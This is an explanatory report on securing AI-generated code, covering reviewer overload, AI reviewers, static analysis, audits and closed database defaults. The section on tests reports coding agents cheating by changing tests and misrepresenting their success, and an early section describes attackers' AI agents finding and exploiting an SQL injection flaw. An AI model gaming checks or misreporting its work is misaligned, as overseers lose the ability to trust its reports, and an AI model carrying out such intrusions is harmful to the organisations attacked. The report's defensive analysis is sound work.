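But people can misjudge what they have to lose. One exposed app mentioned by Axios held a couple's plans for a holiday in Belgium, including their hotel and dinner reservations. Most people would have no use for the data, but a burglar could learn from it when the couple will be away. An app without personal data can still contain a secret key that lets strangers spend its owner's money. The risk can also increase as a small tool grows. The secretary may start with a list of first names, then add phone numbers because members ask for them, without reconsidering who can read the table.

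### Attackers with agents

Obscurity used to give an app some protection, because few attackers would spend an afternoon on a club's website. That protection is weakening now that attackers can have an AI agent search for flaws.

On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). The attackers combine software that security professionals built to test defences with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. Their agents search everything a target has on the internet for weaknesses and try to exploit them in quick succession. Some victims suffered outages, and attackers broke into the systems of others.

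The security company CrowdStrike gave Johnson an example from Argentina. An attacker chose a healthcare organisation and asked the model to find a way in, without telling it which services to attack or how to explore them. After 90 minutes, it had found and exploited an SQL injection flaw. The attacker needed little skill and, much like the non-developer who described an app, let an AI work out the rest.

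The attacks that the NCSC observed exploited no new kinds of weakness. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* lists faulty programming interfaces, default or leaked passwords and keys, and configuration mistakes. Secret keys in browser code and databases without row-level security are similar flaws. The reports concern attacks on organisations, and neither mentions an attack on an app made with an app builder, so the risk to such apps is an inference. The inference is fairly safe, because Palmer's script had already checked 1,645 projects by March 2025 without needing an AI agent to choose its targets.

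The NCSC says that good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it has seen, and that fast, large-scale attacks leave many traces for defenders to follow. Its advice includes keeping an inventory of everything reachable from the internet, recording activity in detail and setting traps where no legitimate user would go. A company with a security team can do these things, but the club's secretary has no such team and may first hear of a break-in from a member whose details have turned up elsewhere.

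## How teams divide the reviewing of generated code

Unlike the club's secretary, a programmer on a team has a colleague to read the code, who may spot the missing permission check that the programmer and the agent both overlooked. But colleagues have limited time to review code, and at some companies agents have made the number of changes grow much faster than the number of reviewers.

### Minutes per change

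A hypothetical team of six engineers, each spending five hours a week on code review, has 1,800 minutes for reviewing. If the team produces 60 changes a week, each can get 30 minutes. If agents raise that to 180 changes and total review time stays the same, each can get only ten minutes.

If the team keeps spending 30 minutes on each change it reads, 120 changes a week will go unread. Releasing those changes unread cuts the review rate to a third. Spending less time on each change so that the team can read them all keeps the review rate at 100% but probably lowers the detection rate. Holding back the unread changes maintains both rates, but 480 changes will be waiting after four weeks, and there will be pressure to release them.

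*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but had only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so the load per reviewer had doubled.

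The share of pull requests that got any human review fell from 89% to 68% as AI reviewers took over much of the work. The total number of pull requests more than tripled, so the number that no other person reviewed grew roughly ninefold. The share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share approved without comment stayed at about half. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but the number they approved without comment doubled, though such an approval can follow a careful reading.

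Reverts, which undo an earlier change, did not grow as a share of all pull requests. He and colleagues read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that many defects never lead to a revert. Reverts are a particularly poor measure of security because a team reverts a change only after noticing a problem, and a missing permission check has no visible symptoms.

This company also gave its engineers unlimited use of AI tools, so others may see a smaller surge. Still, *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) cites similar trends in Faros AI's data on 22,000 developers. Between each organisation's periods of lowest and highest AI adoption, median time in review rose by 441.5%, and the number of pull requests merged without review rose by 31.3%.

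For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company and surveyed 2,590 others there in July and August. Of those who could compare, 56% said keeping up with reviews had become harder since AI-assisted authoring began, and 22% said it had become easier. 47% said they now more often reviewed code less thoroughly than they wanted, while 19% said this happened less often. One interviewee said of hurried authors that "they want an approval, they don't want a review".

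### Polish, missing intent and fatigue

Practitioners blame shallow review on more than a lack of time. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) collected 38,709 web articles and Reddit threads for *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, removed irrelevant ones, and randomly sampled 3,100 from 2025 and 2026. An AI model labelled the claims in the sample and attached a quotation to each label. The researchers then worked out, largely by hand, how the claims were related. Their theory, published in July, connects 26 factors through 67 relationships.

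Most accounts of why flaws get through review begin with the volume of code. Reviewers with too much to read start skimming and miss more flaws. The problem is worse because generated code tends to look tidy even when it is wrong, and reviewers who take tidiness as a sign of quality approve it sooner.

Generated code may also lack a clear intent. A colleague who wrote a function can usually explain why it works as it does, but when an agent wrote it, there may be nobody to ask. The reviewer then has to spend time reconstructing the purpose and has less to judge the code against. Long hours of this tire reviewers, who then lose the motivation to look closely. Reviewers who skim also learn less about the project, which makes them worse at reviewing the next change.

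Some practitioners say they read generated code sceptically, as they would the work of an overconfident junior colleague. This takes longer but, in their experience, catches more flaws.

All of this is opinion, and Agarwal and colleagues present it as a theory to test. They did not count flaws in any code. People with strong views post more, some of the articles promote products, and an AI may have written some of the texts. The account of workload fits the silent approvals that He and colleagues measured. The account of polish has less evidence behind it. The eye-tracking experiment did not test whether polish makes reviewers less careful, because people had written all of the code.

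Missing intent may be easier to recover than these accounts suggest, at least for permissions, because a reviewer can ask whoever requested the page which users should be able to edit a record.

### Who does the extra work

For *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), Rahman, Alam and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries about pull requests the respondents perceived as largely AI-written. More than three quarters had reviewed at least ten of these. The paper introduces the term "reviewability debt" for the work left to a reviewer when a change arrives without a clear reason, adequate testing or someone who takes responsibility for it. One respondent called it unfair when a submission "saves the author ten minutes and costs the reviewer an hour".

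Most respondents (77.8%) said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. Few rejected these pull requests on principle, but many set conditions for reviewing them. Two thirds wanted automated tests to pass first, 56.9% wanted a clear description, and 41.8% wanted evidence that a known person would maintain the code. The most common reason for putting off a review was a vague or generic AI-written description.

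Respondents also rated how likely they were to accept a change without further explanation if its tests passed. For a refactoring, which reorganises code and should leave its behaviour unchanged, 52.3% were likely to accept a person's version and 19.7% an AI's. For code that handles logins or other security functions, the shares were 8.4% and 5.4%. Reviewers evidently want explanations for sensitive code whoever wrote it. The questions about AI always came second and put more emphasis on human explanation, so Rahman and colleagues treat the gaps between the human and AI figures as upper limits.

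These answers are stated intentions, mostly from people who work on established open-source projects or use professional networks, and nobody checked how the respondents review in practice. A reviewer who says they demand an explanation for security code also has to recognise that the code concerns security, and the profile page might look like an ordinary feature with passing tests.

Not all reviewers complain about careless authors, either. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 31% said authors were disrespectful of their time less often than before, and 22% said more often. But 49% said authors were more often unable to explain a change, and only 26% said less often. The interviewees complained more about authors, and the researchers had mostly chosen them for their heavy review loads. The burden may therefore fall mainly on a few people whom everyone asks for reviews.

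### What happens to agents' pull requests

Unlike surveys, public pull requests record what reviewers did. Acceptance rates vary widely. *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026) cites an analysis of 567 pull requests made with Claude Code, in which projects accepted 83.8% and merged more than half of those without further changes. *VeeReview* (2026) cites another analysis, in which projects rejected 46.41% of the fixes that agents proposed.

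Neither rate is a good measure of code quality. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 353 rejected pull requests by hand and found signs of technical failure in 35.7%, workflow reasons such as duplication or inactivity in 31.2%, and no clear reason in the rest. Acceptance also varied with a project's history with the agent. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), which covers agents' attempts to make software faster, found that acceptance was 37% in projects new to the agent and 70% in those that had merged at least 20 of its pull requests. In the most accepting projects, 97% of the merged fixes by OpenAI's Codex had no third-party review.

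Those projects may have good reasons to trust the agent, or their reviewers may have stopped checking its work. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) tried to find out which by comparing each reviewer's earlier and later reviews. Their sample was 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests in 2025.

| Measure | Earlier reviews | Later reviews |
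|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | 30.1% | 36.8% |
| Reviews that requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Median time from opening to review | 3.9 hours | 13.5 hours |

Reviewers also wrote about a fifth fewer comments on individual lines in the last tenth of their reviews than in the first. Meanwhile, approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general. Yu and colleagues think reviewers grew used to approving agents' work while their queues lengthened.

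This is some of the first evidence on how trust in agents develops over months. But all four main agents received updates during the year. If their code improved, reviewers had good reason to approve more of it and comment less. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of the code's quality, so the fall in comments is weaker evidence of carelessness than they suggest.

Agarwal and colleagues found an apparently opposite trend on GitHub. The share of merged agent pull requests without human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, close to the rate for human-written ones. Both trends could be real, since projects may have one more person review each change, but less closely. The share that counts as reviewed also depends on whether the developer who started the agent is treated as a reviewer or as the author, because in 40.1% of agent pull requests that developer was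 the only person who examined the code.

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compares 37,623 pull requests by five agents with a matched set by people, all from December 2024 to July 2025. Claude Code's pull requests waited longest for a first human review, a median of 12.6 hours. Agents' code was less likely than people's to contain suspicious patterns, such as a password written into the program (odds ratio 0.63). However, searching added code for such patterns is unlikely to reveal missing checks.

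### Amazon's disputed rule

In March 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon would have senior engineers approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. The newspaper had obtained an internal briefing and an email from Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, according to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*. The briefing described a "trend of incidents" linked to "Gen-AI assisted changes" and other factors. Earlier that month, Amazon's website and shopping app had been down for nearly six hours after a software code error, according to Techzine's *Amazon calls engineers together after AI-related outages*.

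Amazon disputed much of this in a statement to Fortune (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*). The company said that junior and mid-level engineers did not need senior approval for AI-assisted changes. It also said that only one of the incidents discussed at the meeting was related to AI, that none involved AI-written code, and that the meeting was a regular weekly review.

Both accounts could be partly true. The email may have announced a plan that Amazon then narrowed or dropped. An AI tool can also contribute to an outage without writing any code, such as by changing a system's settings. Techzine mentions a separate 13-hour interruption at Amazon's cloud business in December, after engineers let the company's Kiro tool make changes. The public record does not establish whether the sign-off rule took effect, so it can't show whether such a rule works.

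Amazon cut 16,000 corporate jobs in January, and several engineers told the Financial Times that they had a larger number of urgent incidents to handle afterwards. Amazon denies that the cuts caused more disruptions. If the engineers are right, a sign-off rule would have added work for people who already had too much.

In June, *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* (Hembree, 2026), an article on a local news site, reported that Amazon's top security engineer considers human approval too inconsistent to rely on. By November, Amazon had revised its role guidelines for software engineers to emphasise results for customers over how much AI they use, according to *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026). The revision might reduce the pressure to produce more changes, but it does not determine who reviews them.

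### What each rule could change

Teams can choose from many rules for dividing reviews, most of which are based on advice or opinion. A rule can get more changes reviewed, help reviewers find more in the changes they examine, or direct their attention to where it matters most.

| Practice | What it could change | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Senior sign-off | Review rate, and detection rate if the senior engineer knows the code | Advised, with indirect support for choosing reviewers who know the code |
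| Small changes | Detection rate | Larger agent changes merge less often; effect on flaws not established |
| Disclosure of AI use | Time and attention per change | One experiment found longer reading but did not measure flaws found |
| Keeping the prompt with the code | Detection rate for departures from the request | Reviewers used prompts in one experiment; effect on flaws not measured |
| An author who must explain the change | Review rate and detection rate | Popular in surveys |
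| A security checklist | Detection rate | Tested on human-written code, with no clear gain over a plain instruction |
| Review scaled to risk | Which changes get the most time | In use, and studied at Meta |

Requiring a senior engineer to sign off guarantees that someone opens the change, but what they find depends on what they know. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites research in which familiarity with the changed code was among the strongest predictors of finding defects. In the vulnerability study by Braz and colleagues, years of experience predicted little. The evidence therefore favors choosing a reviewer who knows that part of the system over choosing one by job title.

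Requiring sign-off also concentrates reviewing among fewer people. In the invented team, suppose two of the six engineers are senior and the other four make 120 of the 180 weekly changes. The two seniors have a combined 600 minutes a week for review, which gives them five minutes for each change they must approve, even if they review nothing else. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers so that nobody gets too used to approving agents' work. They did not test this, and rotation could send changes to people who know the code less well.

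Small changes are easier to hold in mind. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites work in which larger pull requests were less likely to be merged for every agent studied. Reviewers may find large changes harder to assess, but those changes may also be worse or less welcome. Splitting 600 lines into six parts still leaves 600 lines to read, and a reviewer who sees one part at a time can miss a fault that depends on two of them. Splitting a change also does nothing for old, unprotected code outside the diff.

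**Disclosure** helps a reviewer decide how closely to look, but it loses its value when almost everything carries the same label. At the company He and colleagues studied, about 90% of pull requests had the AI label by the end of the study period. When Newman and colleagues asked which practices were helpful, only 10% of respondents put information about how a change was made, including the use of AI, among their top two. Rahman and colleagues also consider disclosure too weak on its own and want a record of what the AI generated, what a person revised, which checks that person ran, and who will maintain the result.

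Many projects start by requiring disclosure of AI use. Rahman and colleagues cite a study that found AI policies in 118 of 1,000 popular GitHub projects. About half of the policies required disclosure, and 74% required human involvement.

**Keeping the prompt** lets reviewers compare the code with the request, as some participants did in the eye-tracking experiment. The tool Entire saves prompts and the agent's actions alongside commits. Comparing the code with the prompt can't expose the profile flaw, but a reviewer may notice that the prompt never mentioned permissions and learn that nobody told the agent who may edit a record. A short statement of what the change should and should not allow would be quicker to read than a long conversation with an agent.

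An author who must explain a change has to read it first, so the code is examined once before a colleague spends any time on it. Self-review before submission was the most popular practice on Newman and colleagues' list, with 27% placing it in their top two. More than half of Rahman's respondents would ask newcomers who seemed to be submitting low-effort AI work to show that they understood it.

A written explanation is weak evidence that an author understands the code, because an agent can write that too. Answers to follow-up questions are harder to fake, especially in conversation. A reviewer who asks what the profile code does will probably get a correct description of how it saves a phone number. A better question is what happens if one member sends another member's number, which an author who doesn't know can find out by trying it.

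A security checklist can give less experienced authors such questions. In Braz's later experiment, however, reviewers given a checklist did not clearly do better than those simply told to look for security problems. A team could put that instruction in the template for every pull request, though people might stop noticing it after seeing it many times.

**Review scaled to risk** means giving some changes little attention. If 30 of the invented team's 180 changes involve logins, payments or personal data, the team can spend 30 minutes on each of those and six minutes on each of the others. This catches more of the serious flaws than spending ten minutes on every change, provided that most of those flaws are in the 30 changes and the extra time helps reviewers find them. Rahman's respondents also suggested asking for evidence suited to the change, such as a plan for undoing a database change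 or approval from the person responsible for permissions.

Newman and colleagues cite a 2026 study of RADAR, a system Meta uses to automate the review of low-risk changes. Such a system depends on sorting changes correctly. A rule based on a change's title or size could easily class "update my profile" as routine. A rule that covers any code able to read or alter personal data would send that change to someone who knows how permissions should work.

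## Automated checks, AI reviewers and safe defaults

Even the right reviewer has limited time to examine a risky change. Automated checks can examine every change at several points before the code is released, but the club's profile page, which lets one member overwrite another's record, could still pass most of them.

| Safeguard | What it handles well | Effect on a missing access check | Skill the user needs |
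|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | Features that stop working | Finds it only if somebody tests that rule | Knowing which rule to test |
| Static analysis | Known dangerous patterns | Usually misses it | Telling real problems from false alarms |
| Secret scan | Passwords and keys left in code | Misses it | Little |
| Dependency scan | Packages with published flaws | Misses it | Little, if an update is enough |
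| AI reviewer | Many kinds of bug | Sometimes finds it | Judging the explanation |
| Deployment gate | Findings that people would ignore | Depends on the checks behind the gate | Little, unless the user can override it |
| Limits on the agent | Damage during the work | None | Setting the limits up |
| Closed defaults | Access that nobody meant to grant | Often blocks the access | Deciding who should have access |

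### Tests, and who writes them

A test runs part of a program and compares the result with the expected one. Many teams run all their tests automatically before anyone reviews a change. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* cites research in which more than 90% of the GitHub projects examined had set up this kind of automation.

An ordinary test of the profile page logs in as Ana, changes her phone number and checks that the new number appears. Ana is member 101, and a test that would expose the flaw has her try to edit Ben, who is member 102:

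```python
log_in("ana")
reply = save_profile(member=102, phone="555 0199")
assert reply.status == 403
```

The last line requires the server to answer with 403, the web's code for "forbidden". The faulty page would save the number instead, so the test would fail. This test is no harder to write than the ordinary one, but somebody has to consider that a member might misuse the site.

Agents usually write tests along with their code, but these tests are weak evidence that the code is safe. An agent that overlooked a rule when writing the code is unlikely to test for it. In the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, one agent's code passed 33 checks written by the agent but failed every security test.

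An agent can also pass a test without doing the work, for instance by changing the test. In the security startup Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker, cheating rates across 25 scenarios were 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, and in double figures for several other models, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found severe cases of agents misrepresenting their success in about 2% of 8,600 real sessions. A test is stronger evidence if a person chose it and the agent can't edit it.

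### Static analysis

Static analysis inspects code without running it. As *SPLASH* (2026) explains, it is very good at flagging dangerous code that is present, but a missing check often leaves no pattern for a rule to match. Duarte, Oke and colleagues (2026), in *ABSENTIA*, illustrate the difference with two flaws in an invoicing program, which come down to these lines:

```python
db.execute(f"SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE memo LIKE '%{q}%'")
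Invoice.query.filter(Invoice.id == invoice_id).first()
```

The first line pastes a visitor's search text, `q`, straight into a database command. This allows SQL injection and is wrong in any program, so one rule can cover every program. The second line fetches the invoice whose number the visitor asked for. This is a flaw only if each invoice belongs to a particular account. If everyone shares the invoices, the same line is correct, so a general rule isn't enough to determine whether it is a mistake.

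Duarte and colleagues collected 30 access control flaws that developers had disclosed since the start of 2025 in 25 open-source web applications. Two widely used analysers, CodeQL and Semgrep, found none of them. Semgrep produced an average of 213 findings per case. Some may have been real problems of other kinds, but someone could have worked through all of them without finding the known flaw. A clean scan is therefore very weak evidence that an application's access controls work correctly.

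Static analysis also takes some skill to use, because someone has to decide which findings matter. A non-developer can paste the report into the agent and ask for repairs. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (Surikov, 2026) presents a pipeline, published in August, that automates this step. A Claude model writes a short Python program, and the scanners CodeQL and Bandit examine it while a second AI reviews it. The first model then repairs the program using the second AI's findings and background on similar real-world flaws and attacks, and the scanners check the result.

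Across 80 runs with four Claude models, scanner findings fell by 42% on average after a model repaired the code, from 1.34 to 0.78 per program. They fell by 57% when the repairing model also received the scanners' reports. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the cleanest first drafts, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the fewest findings after the better of the two repair methods. Depending on the model and method, 15% to 22% of repairs introduced at least one new type of finding.

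A loop like this requires no work from the user, which makes it attractive for app builders. But the evidence comes from only 26 prompts, all on weaknesses that the scanners cover. In the more successful version, the same scanners supplied the reports and judged the repairs, so the model may partly have learned what they flag. Success meant fewer findings, whether or not the program still worked. None of the nine categories of weakness was a missing check on who may use which record, so the 57% can't be applied to the profile page.

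### Keys and packages

A secret scan searches code for strings that look like passwords or keys. It can catch the key to a paid AI service in a page that every visitor downloads. Even a non-developer can follow the remedy, which is to cancel the key and have the agent store a new one on the server. But a secret scan would not have solved the problem at Moltbook, where the fault was the unprotected database, not the key.

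A dependency scan checks an application's packages against lists of published flaws. The usual remedy is an update, which an agent can install. The scan can't detect a flaw that nobody has published, and a warning doesn't prove that the application uses the faulty part of the package. Updating packages also doesn't fix mistakes in the application's own access rules, such as who can edit a member's record.

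### How many bugs an AI reviewer finds

An AI reviewer reads a code change and comments on it, as a colleague would. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested AI reviewers on a 1,800-task benchmark published in October. Each task is an old pull request containing a bug that people later confirmed. The reviewer gets the change, its description and the project as it stood at the time, but isn't told that there is a bug. It lists its findings in order of severity, and three AI models then judge whether any of them matches the confirmed bug.

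The best agent, running Claude Opus 5, had the bug among its top five findings in 71.9% of the 1,000 tasks from public projects, compared with 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier. The Opus 5 agent found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before merging and 64.2% of those that people discovered only afterwards. A review cost about $3 and took about ten minutes.

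The benchmark does not measure the false-alarm rate. Claude Opus 5 reported about six findings per review, while each task had only one known bug. Nobody checked whether the other findings were real bugs, trivial remarks or mistakes. A team considering such a tool would need to know the false-alarm rate, since its engineers would have to read every finding.

Agents' results were up to 25.5% lower on the other 800 tasks, which came from two very large private codebases at one company. One reason is that only 22.8% of the bugs there were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% in the public projects. The odds of finding a bug were 2.6 times as high when it was visible in the changed lines. Missing permission checks are often among the less visible bugs.

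The main agents opened the faulty file in 95.6% of runs but identified the bug in only 56.2%. In one task, every model approved a condition that contradicted both a comment and the pull request's description of what it was supposed to do. Agents ran code in only about 8% of their steps.

Yang, He and colleagues conclude that teams can drop human review only for narrow changes with little at stake. For anything consequential, they recommend using the agent as an additional reviewer and leaving the final decision to an accountable person. The profile page is a small change, but it gives access to home addresses, so a person should review it.

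### What a second checker adds

Suppose a tool catches a share t of all flaws and is as good at finding the ones a person missed as any others. The earlier formula then becomes:

**flaws released = n × f × (1 − r × d) × (1 − t)**

The careful reviewer from the first example caught 9 of 20 flaws. If a tool with t = 0.4 checks the same code, it catches 8. How much this helps depends on how many of those 8 are among the 11 the reviewer missed.

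| Overlap between person and tool | Tool's catches among the 11 missed flaws | Flaws released |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 3 |
| As expected by chance | 4.4 | 6.6 |
| Complete | 0 | 11 |

The formula describes the middle row. A tool that catches only flaws the person has already found adds nothing, however well it scores on a benchmark.

The results for Claude Opus 5 show a mild overlap between the bugs that people miss and those that the agent misses. The benchmark includes 500 public bugs that human reviewers had caught and 500 that they had missed. If the agent had found 71.9% of each kind, people and agent together would have caught 86%, but they caught 82.1% because the agent did worse on the bugs that people had missed. The overlap may be greater for missing permission checks, which give both people and tools little to notice.

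A tool can also lower r. If the careful reviewer stops reading because of the tool, 12 of the 20 flaws get through, one more than when the reviewer worked without it. Human review became less common at the company He and colleagues studied.

### How AI comments change human review

People who keep reading the code may still read it differently after seeing an AI's comments. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) asked 29 developers averaging 11 years of programming experience to review small Java and Python programs. The researchers had planted 48 problems in the programs, ranging from confusing structure to faulty logic. Some of the 72 reviews started from scratch, some from a review by ChatGPT (running GPT-4), and some from a supposedly automatic review that listed every planted problem.

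Developers found a median of 50% of the planted problems whether or not they started from ChatGPT's review. ChatGPT's reviews already contained 42% of the problems on average, so the developers who started from them added little. They kept 89% of the issues ChatGPT had raised and tended to focus on the lines it had mentioned. Together, the reviews written from scratch covered 484 different lines, compared with 371 for those that started from ChatGPT's comments.

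ChatGPT's help increased the number of minor issues reported in the final reviews but not the number of serious ones. In one program, it missed that a conversion to hexadecimal used base 8 instead of 16. Reviews took 56 minutes on average with ChatGPT and 42 without, though this difference could be due to chance.

The experiment used GPT-4, which is now obsolete, and with 24 reviews per condition it could have missed a modest benefit. Developers who received the complete list usually reported every planted problem, so a better AI reviewer should lead to better final reviews. Focusing on the AI's comments does the most harm when the AI has missed something serious. Tufano and colleagues therefore recommend that people review the code themselves before they read those comments. This takes longer, but it keeps the two searches separate, which should reduce the overlap in the formula.

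In a company, an AI reviewer's comments also create work for the developer who made the change. Cihan, Haratian and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Code Review In Practice*, studied an AI reviewer, also based on GPT-4, at the home appliance maker Beko. They analysed 4,335 pull requests, 1,568 of which had received automatic reviews. Developers marked 73.8% of the AI's comments as resolved and did not act on the other 26.2%, some of which were wrong or unrelated to the task.

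The average time to close a pull request rose from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes, but it fell by about half in one of the three projects, so the AI reviewer can't be the only cause. People left roughly as many comments as before, which suggests that the AI reviewer added to human review rather than replacing it. Most of the 22 developers surveyed thought that code quality had improved slightly, but one worried that reviewers might assume the AI reviewer would have flagged any other problem. The study didn't count the bugs that reached users, so its results don't show whether the extra time was worthwhile.

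Developers elsewhere have acted on AI comments less often. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) found that projects adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions from AI agents and 56.5% of those from people. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) cites a 40% resolution rate for comments from a tool at Google. These rates measure different things, and developers can accept trivial suggestions as easily as important ones.

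AI reviewers don't seem to have solved the problem of review volume either. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, developers who used AI for reviewing reported slightly more difficulty with the number of reviews than those who didn't. This may be because people with the most to review are the most likely to use AI.

### Searching a whole application for missing checks

A reviewer of a single change can overlook an old page that never had any protection, but an audit covers the whole application. Duarte and colleagues first gave an agent running MiniMax-2.5, an open model, the same 30 cases that CodeQL and Semgrep had failed on. The agent found three flaws. It could take up to 200 turns but used only 59 on average, and in 24 cases it stopped on its own, treating the audit as finished.

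They then had agents list every address where an application accepts requests (typically about 220). An agent examines each address separately, working out which rules should apply and trying to describe a request that would break one. With the same model, this method found 19 of the 30 flaws. For two of the 19, it still reported the flaw after the developers had fixed it.

An audit produced 77 reports on average, and a second AI confirmed about half of those it checked. A security reviewer who judged a sample without seeing the AI's verdicts confirmed 42%. The median audit cost $44, which is cheap for a company with someone who can sort the reports. The club's secretary would get dozens of plausible warnings but have no way to tell which were real.

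An AI auditor can also mistake useless code for a safeguard. Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Suspected Until Inspected*, describe a data analysis program in which users can delete their access tokens. Reduced to its essentials, the code did this:

```javascript
const token = { owner: caller.id, id: requestedId }
if (!mayDelete(caller, token)) throw new ForbiddenError()
await tokens.delete(requestedId)
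```

The first line treats the token as belonging to whoever makes the request, regardless of its real owner, so the permission check on the second line looks correct but lets everyone through. The AI model reported no flaw, and when asked whether anything restricted the deletion, it cited this check.

The researchers' tool, FLINT, makes this judgement with a conventional program instead of the model. The model lists the data that each address reads or changes and the checks that protect that data. The program then traces where the values in each check come from, and counts only the checks it can verify. In a test on 69 pairs of faulty and repaired code, FLINT reported 85.2% of the faulty versions, while the same model working alone reported 46.7%. FLINT also found 112 previously unknown vulnerabilities in popular open-source applications.

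This is a reason to be cautious about the common advice to ask an agent whether its code is secure. The agent might answer, "Yes, line 2 checks permission." That answer is specific and refers to real code, and a non-developer would have no grounds to doubt it.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

The best case for AI auditors comes from PHP, the language behind an estimated 70% of websites. On 21 October 2026 its developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, which OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover. The flaws could let attackers run their own code on a web server without logging in. Websites could be vulnerable even if their own code was sound, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws*. The PHP Foundation had known about the underlying problem since 2024 but had found neither a way to exploit it nor a fix.

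Researchers at the security firm Calif began auditing PHP with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 30 July. By mid-August they had a working demonstration of an attack, according to Okdiario's *Escondidos más de una década en el lenguaje*. Wiz independently found the flaws using GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and said that one researcher had done in a week what would have taken a large team months. Google owns Wiz, which therefore has an interest in praising Google's model, but the flaws were real and had survived for more than a decade. In Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026), Wiz's researchers describe the exploit as at the edge of what people could practically have achieved.

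Experts directed this work. According to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*, Ryan Austin of Calif cautioned that no model finds every bug "with simple prompts". Sorting the results also takes expertise. Michael Daniel, a former White House cybersecurity coordinator, says in Khaleej Times' *'Tech debt coming due'* (2026) that many flaws reported by AI tools are not real or affect software that is never exposed to the internet.

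The PHP flaws also differ from a missing permission check because an auditor can recognise them without knowing what a particular website is for. Both arose because PHP could treat leftover or half-prepared data in its memory as valid, which is a mistake in any program. But to judge the profile page, the auditor has to know or guess what the club wants to let its members do.

### Gates and limits on agents

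Findings help only if somebody acts on them. A deployment gate forces someone to act by blocking a release until certain checks pass. Lovable's default publish dialog is only a warning that users can override.

If a gate blocked releases for every finding, people with 213 findings to clear would look for a way to turn it off. It makes more sense to block releases only for findings that are serious and rarely wrong, such as a working secret key in browser code or a failed test in which one member edits another's record. A gate also misses any flaw its checks don't detect. Lovable's first scan, for example, would have passed the "allow all" policy.

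Limits on what the agent can access prevent damage while it works. An agent that has no password for the live database can't delete members' records, even if a tired user approves the command. It can work on its own branch, using a copy of the database filled with invented members. It also shouldn't be able to edit the permission tests or the gate's settings, since some agents cheat to pass checks. An engineer can set up these limits, but most non-developers need the platform to do it.

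These limits don't improve the code. An agent confined to a copy of the database can still write the faulty profile page, and a person may then release it.

### Defaults that start closed

A closed default makes a missing access rule visible to people who judge an app by running it. If a new table refuses all requests until somebody grants access, forgetting the rule leaves an empty page, and the secretary will notice. With an open default, the same omission leaves a page that works perfectly but exposes everyone's address.

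The danger comes during the repair, when the agent may get the page working again by opening the table to everyone. A platform could instead ask who should see these details, offering choices such as "each member, their own only" or "all members". It could then write the rule itself, test it with two invented accounts, Ana and Ben, and report that Ana could not change Ben's number. The secretary can answer the question and understand the result without reading any code.

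Closed defaults are less effective when the app's own server code controls access. A framework might refuse every request to a page until the code specifies who may use it. A rule that admits any logged-in member would meet that requirement, but Ana could still log in and edit Ben's record. The server should take the member number from the login session and ignore any number the browser sends.

The case for closed defaults is based on this reasoning and on exposures such as Moltbook's, not on a controlled trial. Closed defaults also cause some annoyance, since people who want a public page have to say so. That seems minor compared with an exposure that the owner can't see.

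### Safeguards for each group

Non-developers need safeguards that don't rely on their judgement. Apps should be private by default, database tables should block access by default, and secret keys should stay on the server. The platform should scan and repair code automatically, and block a release only for the few most serious findings. Users should decide who may see and change what, because they can judge this better than any tool can. If the app holds medical records or hundreds of home addresses, someone who can assess the remaining warnings should review it before it goes public.

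Novices need the same protection for anything they publish, but they also need practice. They can look for problems before opening the scanner's report or the AI's review, then work out why they missed any that the tools found. Writing a test in which Ana tries to edit Ben's data is a good exercise because it makes them think about misuse. An automatic repair loop may make their software safer but teach them little, as Shen and Tamkin's experiment suggests.

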